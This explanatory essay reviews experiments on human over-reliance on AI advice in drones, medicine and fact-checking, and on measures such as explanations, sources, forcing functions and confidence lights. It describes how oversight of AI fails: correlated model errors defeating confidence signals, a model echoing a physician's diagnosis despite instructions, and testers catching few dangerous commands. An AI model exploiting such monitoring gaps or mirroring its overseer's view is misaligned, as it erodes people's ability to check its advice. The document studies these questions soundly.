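A designer could stop people from refusing good advice by limiting their options. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks*, tested this with 274 people who each supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as strong wind or a low battery. An earlier version of the paper, *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), describes the procedure. After a 40-second video, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action, such as flying higher or landing at once. Depending on the group, the AI left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one.

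Only the group with a single option saved the drone significantly more often than the others. People in that group also decided faster, but felt less free and found the work less meaningful, and these differences grew over the ten rounds. Narrowing six options to two didn't significantly improve results, even though the right action was always one of the two.

The experiment is a limited test of over-reliance because the AI never removed the right action in the nine scored rounds, so people left with one option could hardly fail. Had it done so, they could only have crashed the drone or done nothing. Removing options improves results as long as the AI errs less often than a person choosing freely, but people can't correct the errors the AI still makes.

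Among participants who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also decided more accurately. Faas and colleagues take this as a reason to design for people's psychological needs. But participants learned after each round whether they had saved the drone, so success may have made them feel more autonomous.

### When the machine is rarely wrong

As an executor improves, a doctor who disagrees with it is less likely to be right. Suppose the doctor judges 10,000 doses independently and is wrong about 10% of them, and that only chance determines whether the doctor and the executor make errors on the same doses.

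| Executor's error rate | Times they disagree | Doctor is right | Executor is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,800 | 900 | 900 |
| 1% | 1,080 | 90 | 990 |
| 0.1% | 1,008 | 9 | 999 |

If an automated system gives wrong advice in 0.1% of 10,000 cases, it makes 10 mistakes. A doctor who is right 90% of the time, and who always kept their own answer, would correct 9 of those mistakes but introduce 999 new ones. A doctor who always followed the system would make only 10 mistakes, even though their rate of switching to wrong advice would be 100%, the worst possible. Over-reliance as researchers measure it can therefore rise while patients become safer.

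A wrong dose of potassium can kill, while a refused one usually causes delay, so counting every mistake equally is too simple. With the earlier invented losses of 1,000 units for a wrong dose and 100 for refusing a right one, the doctor's insistence prevents about as much loss as it causes when the executor is wrong 1% of the time. When the executor is wrong 0.1% of the time, insisting causes about eleven times as much loss as it prevents.

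This argument against the doctor depends on averages. If the executor were wrong one time in five for patients with an unusual mix of drugs, like patient B earlier, the same doctor would be right in 69% of disagreements about those patients. A doctor who can recognise such patients still has good reason to overrule the executor in their cases.

People's judgments can also help a more accurate system if their errors differ from its own. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups combining people and AI models did better than groups of either alone because people and models made systematically different mistakes. The diagnoses were pooled, so no one had to decide whether to defer to the AI.

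A hospital could therefore respond to a disagreement by gathering more evidence before deciding whose answer to follow. At an error rate of 0.1%, repeating the blood test after every disagreement would add about one test for every ten doses. Most of these tests would confirm that the executor was right, but each is a small burden compared with a wrong infusion. The doctor's time is a larger burden, because the doctor would have to judge all 10,000 doses before seeing the executor's answer.

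## Measures meant to reduce over-reliance

A hospital could try to stop its doctors from following the executor's mistakes by explaining the advice, changing when they see it, showing how reliable it is, or training and testing the doctors. A useful measure has to help doctors tell right advice from wrong, because one that reduces over-reliance can also make them reject right advice. In the earlier example of 100 doses, the doctor switched to the executor's answer in half of their disagreements and was right 75 times. If a warning halved the switching rate for right and wrong advice alike, the doctor would be right only 72 or 73 times.

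### Why explanations often persuade

Explaining an AI's answer is supposed to help people notice faulty reasoning and reject the answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with 1,626 participants on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance exam. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that copying its answers would not be the best strategy.

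On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the words behind the AI's answer were also highlighted, the figure was 88%. Explanations like this made no significant difference to overall accuracy in this task or the other two.

That average combined two opposite effects. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions. On the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could see those mistakes unaided.

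An explanation of this kind argues for an answer, and a skilled writer can argue for a wrong one. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for every option that needed an explanation, in the same tone whether the option was right or wrong. Language models can do this too. People may also treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content.

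### When explanations make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide, not always consciously, whether checking is worth the effort. In a simple version of their account, a person checks when:

chance the advice is wrong × chance that checking corrects it × value of a right answer > effort of checking

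If the AI is wrong one time in five and checking always gives the right answer, checking is worth 10 cents of effort when a right answer pays 50 cents, but only a fifth of a cent when it pays 1 cent. An explanation helps if it makes checking easy enough that the person decides to check.

In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some groups it also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

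| What the researchers changed | Effect on following wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| Highlighted route, small or medium maze | No clear difference |
| Highlighted route, large maze | Fell |
| Route written out as "left, up, right..." | No clear difference from giving no explanation |
| Part of the route after the wall turned blue | Fell to zero, among 15 people |
| Pay for a right answer rose from 1 cent to 50 | Fell |

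People could find the exit of a small maze about as easily as they could check the route. In a large maze, following a coloured line was far easier than solving it, but following written directions was not. Overall accuracy also rose in the large mazes, so people were not simply rejecting more suggestions.

Explanations work unusually well for mazes, because anyone can see when a route crosses a wall. A paragraph defending a wrong potassium dose may contain no such visible flaw. For step 4, the nearest equivalent would be to show the proposed rate beside the hospital's limit, and the blood result beside the patient's name and the time of the sample, so that a doctor can check them in seconds.

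The account also predicts that people will check less as the automated system improves. If the system is wrong once in 1,000 times instead of once in five, the expected gain from each check is 200 times smaller. Doctors also have to do the checking, while patients bear most of the harm from missed errors, so skipping a check may suit the doctor better than the patient.

### Explanations from language models

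Language models produce fluent explanations by default. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and some answers came with three links to sources.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
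|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is what a hospital would want. Overall accuracy was about 53% with sources alone, 48% with explanations alone and 45% with neither.

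The sources added about half a minute per question when the answer was wrong. They help only if people use them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When people opened a source for a wrong answer, they answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't. However, people who open sources may already be more careful. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the sources that language models provide.

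Explanations may also reduce the checking that makes sources useful. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) found that people in a fact-checking experiment consulted the evidence less often when they had a written explanation, though they returned to it when the explanation seemed weak. People notice a weak explanation more easily when it contradicts itself. Kim and colleagues found that 70% of people accepted wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Missing steps are harder to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that leaving a step out of a chain of reasoning barely affected people's trust, and that people trusted flawed reasoning more when they agreed with its conclusion.

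One remedy is to argue both sides. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge a model's answers to science and mathematics problems too hard for most of them to solve. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. The published accuracy figures imply these acceptance rates:

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
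|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |
| The model's full working | 76% | 55% |

Showing arguments for and against was the only addition that raised acceptance of right answers and clearly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. But each group had only 25 people, and a gap of 53% to 47% could easily be due to chance. People who saw the model's full working judged the same share of answers correctly overall (60%), by accepting more answers, both right and wrong. The result is a reason to run a larger trial, and it fits the proposal for agents that set out both options when a request leaves a choice open.

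### Making people think first

Another approach is to interrupt people before they can accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions. The term comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

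Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give an answer first, which they could then revise. Buçinca and colleagues first analysed these three designs as one group, then compared them with one another and found no significant differences.

| Picking the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forced to think |
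|---|---|---|---|
| Right, across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The interruptions cut over-reliance, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, the averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. For the whole decision, including the replacement, the fall in over-reliance was too small to rule out chance.

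Average trust and willingness to use the system did not differ significantly between the designs, although researchers often cite this experiment as evidence that people dislike the designs that work. Participants did rate the designs that interrupted them as more complex, and those who trusted and liked their system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A clearer drawback was the uneven benefit. People who enjoy demanding thought got the whole decision right more often when interrupted (11% of the time, up from 2%, when the AI was wrong), while others showed no significant gain.

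An interruption can also direct people's attention to something specific. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Before judging the draft, some answered questions about what the plan assumed, some about what would happen if a step changed, and some both. Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the work feel harder. Asking both kinds did not help further and may have done harm. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a designer who relied on users' opinions would have chosen the less effective measure.

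For the potassium plan, the executor could ask the doctor whether Tuesday's kidney result, which the plan relies on, still holds. Answering takes less effort than working out the dose, and the question directs the doctor to a fact the executor may have wrong. This method can't reveal an assumption missing from the list.

### Which should answer first, doctor or AI?

If seeing advice first pulls people towards it, doctors should do better when they commit to a diagnosis beforehand. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared getting the AI's advice before and after making a diagnosis, with 70 American physicians. The researchers, who included Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, list where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticise each diagnosis.

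| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician with ordinary references | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians scored higher with the AI than with ordinary references, whether they answered before or after seeing its answer. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored about 9 points higher than those who answered first. A designer worried about over-reliance might expect the opposite, but the AI's advice was usually good and contained no planted errors, so the trial can't show whether answering first protects physicians from bad advice.

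In the study, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI's supposedly independent analysis tended to agree with them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, but only 3% of the time when it hadn't. Telling the model to disregard the physician's view did not reliably prevent this. Because a second opinion that copies the first adds little, the executor should record its dose before it receives the doctor's, and the software should then show both.

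When the AI went second, the score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The 75% baseline came from the same physicians' first answers, so some of the improvement may come from looking at the case twice. Everett and colleagues credit the structured design for the gain, because an earlier trial with the same cases and an ordinary chatbot found no significant benefit. That is plausible, but the participants in the newer study also had more experience with AI. Cases took about ten and a half minutes when the AI went first and about a minute longer when it went second, but the difference was not significant in the main analysis. Nearly all the physicians enjoyed using the system, so physicians won't necessarily dislike the extra structure.

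### Warning lights for doubtful advice

A confidence signal shows people which cases need more thought. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence did better than they or the AI did alone. However, Palod and colleagues cite an earlier study in which confidence scores changed how much people trusted the AI but didn't make their decisions more accurate.

A second trial from Lahore tested such a signal on physicians. The researchers' first trial had found that trained physicians scored lower when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors. In the second, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light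 signal for each case.

According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light would depend on how confident three models were in the recommendation. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which was itself the system under review. The light would be red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

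*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that the group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence here that a measure can help doctors who face wrong advice, though the true effect could be quite small. The score covers all six cases, so if the whole gain came from the three with errors, it was about 15 points on those. But the signals might also have encouraged physicians to accept sound advice in the other cases. The physicians saw the accuracy figure and the lights together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

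The rating models may also recognise planted errors more easily than errors a model makes naturally. A researcher who alters a recommendation introduces a mistake ChatGPT didn't make, and other models may well disagree with it. Models are more likely to share natural errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 older models on more than 12,000 test questions with ten options each. On 160 questions, all 37 models were wrong, and on seven of those, at least 36 chose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models tend to agree more when both are wrong, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

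Suppose each of the three models gives full confidence to 10% of wrong recommendations. A wrong recommendation then gets a green light once in 1,000 times if the models fail independently, but 100 times in 1,000 if they always fail on the same cases, and the doctor sees what looks like unanimous agreement. Averaging can also hide useful disagreement. If two models give 95% and the third gives 40%, the average is 77%, which would show as orange if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 75%. A hospital could show a red light whenever any one model gives low confidence, though this would cause more false alarms.

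If a blood sample is mislabelled, a green light could leave the doctor worse off than no light, because it discourages the repeat test that would reveal the mistake.

### Training, planted errors and rotation

Training people before they use a system is meant to prepare them to question its advice. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act relies partly on such training, since it calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The first Lahore trial can't show whether training helps, because all its physicians had been trained. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching about bias did. Medical schools are nevertheless starting to offer such training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that gave second-year students a lecture on AI's limitations and then practice with a chatbot.

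Airports test screeners while they work. X-ray machines insert images of guns, knives or bombs into pictures of real passengers' bags, a method called threat image projection. When the screener marks the suspicious item, the machine reveals that it was a test. Real bombs are so rare that a screener might never see one, and people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. The inserted images make threats appear more often and let managers measure each screener's catch rate.

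A doctor who reviews 50 potassium orders a night from an automated system that gets one order in 1,000 wrong would see a real error about once in 20 nights. Planting one error a night to test the doctor would raise that to about 21 errors in 20 nights. Estimating the share of errors caught to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 planted errors, which is 100 nights for one doctor or ten nights for a team of ten.

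The comparison with airports is imperfect because a screener looks for an object in a picture, while a doctor judges a recommendation. The effect of practice on screeners may not predict its effect on doctors. Staff may also learn to recognise the planted errors and miss different ones. In a hospital, software would have to block every planted order from reaching the pump, even if the doctor approved it, and the doctor would need to know immediately that it was a test.

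Airports also limit how long a screener watches the X-ray screen without a break. Rotating screeners can restore their attention but can't raise it above its starting level. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands when they were fresh, so replacing them every few minutes would still have let most through.

### Which measures help people tell right advice from wrong

| Effect | Measures | How close the tests come to a ward |
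|---|---|---|
| People caught more wrong advice without losing accuracy overall | Links to sources; explanations that make an error easy to see | Online participants answering factual questions or solving mazes |
| People relied less on wrong advice, but apparently on right advice too | Delays, advice on request, answering first | Online participants judging meals |
| Scores rose, but the average doesn't separate right advice from wrong | Traffic lights with an accuracy figure; structured comparison with an AI | Physicians with written cases |
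| No test above shows an effect on following AI advice | Training, planted errors, rotation | Airports use planted threats and breaks, but for a different task |

Arguments for and against an answer may belong in the top row, but there is too little evidence to place them there. Questions about a plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance, but it is less clear how they affected reliance on right advice. Ordinary explanations don't belong in any row because they often increase reliance on both right and wrong advice.

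None of the experiments on AI advice took place during real work, and each lasted a single session. A red light may get a physician's attention in a 75-minute trial partly because it is new. After a year of night shifts, most of which had harmless alarms, the same physician may dismiss it as quickly as any other approval request.
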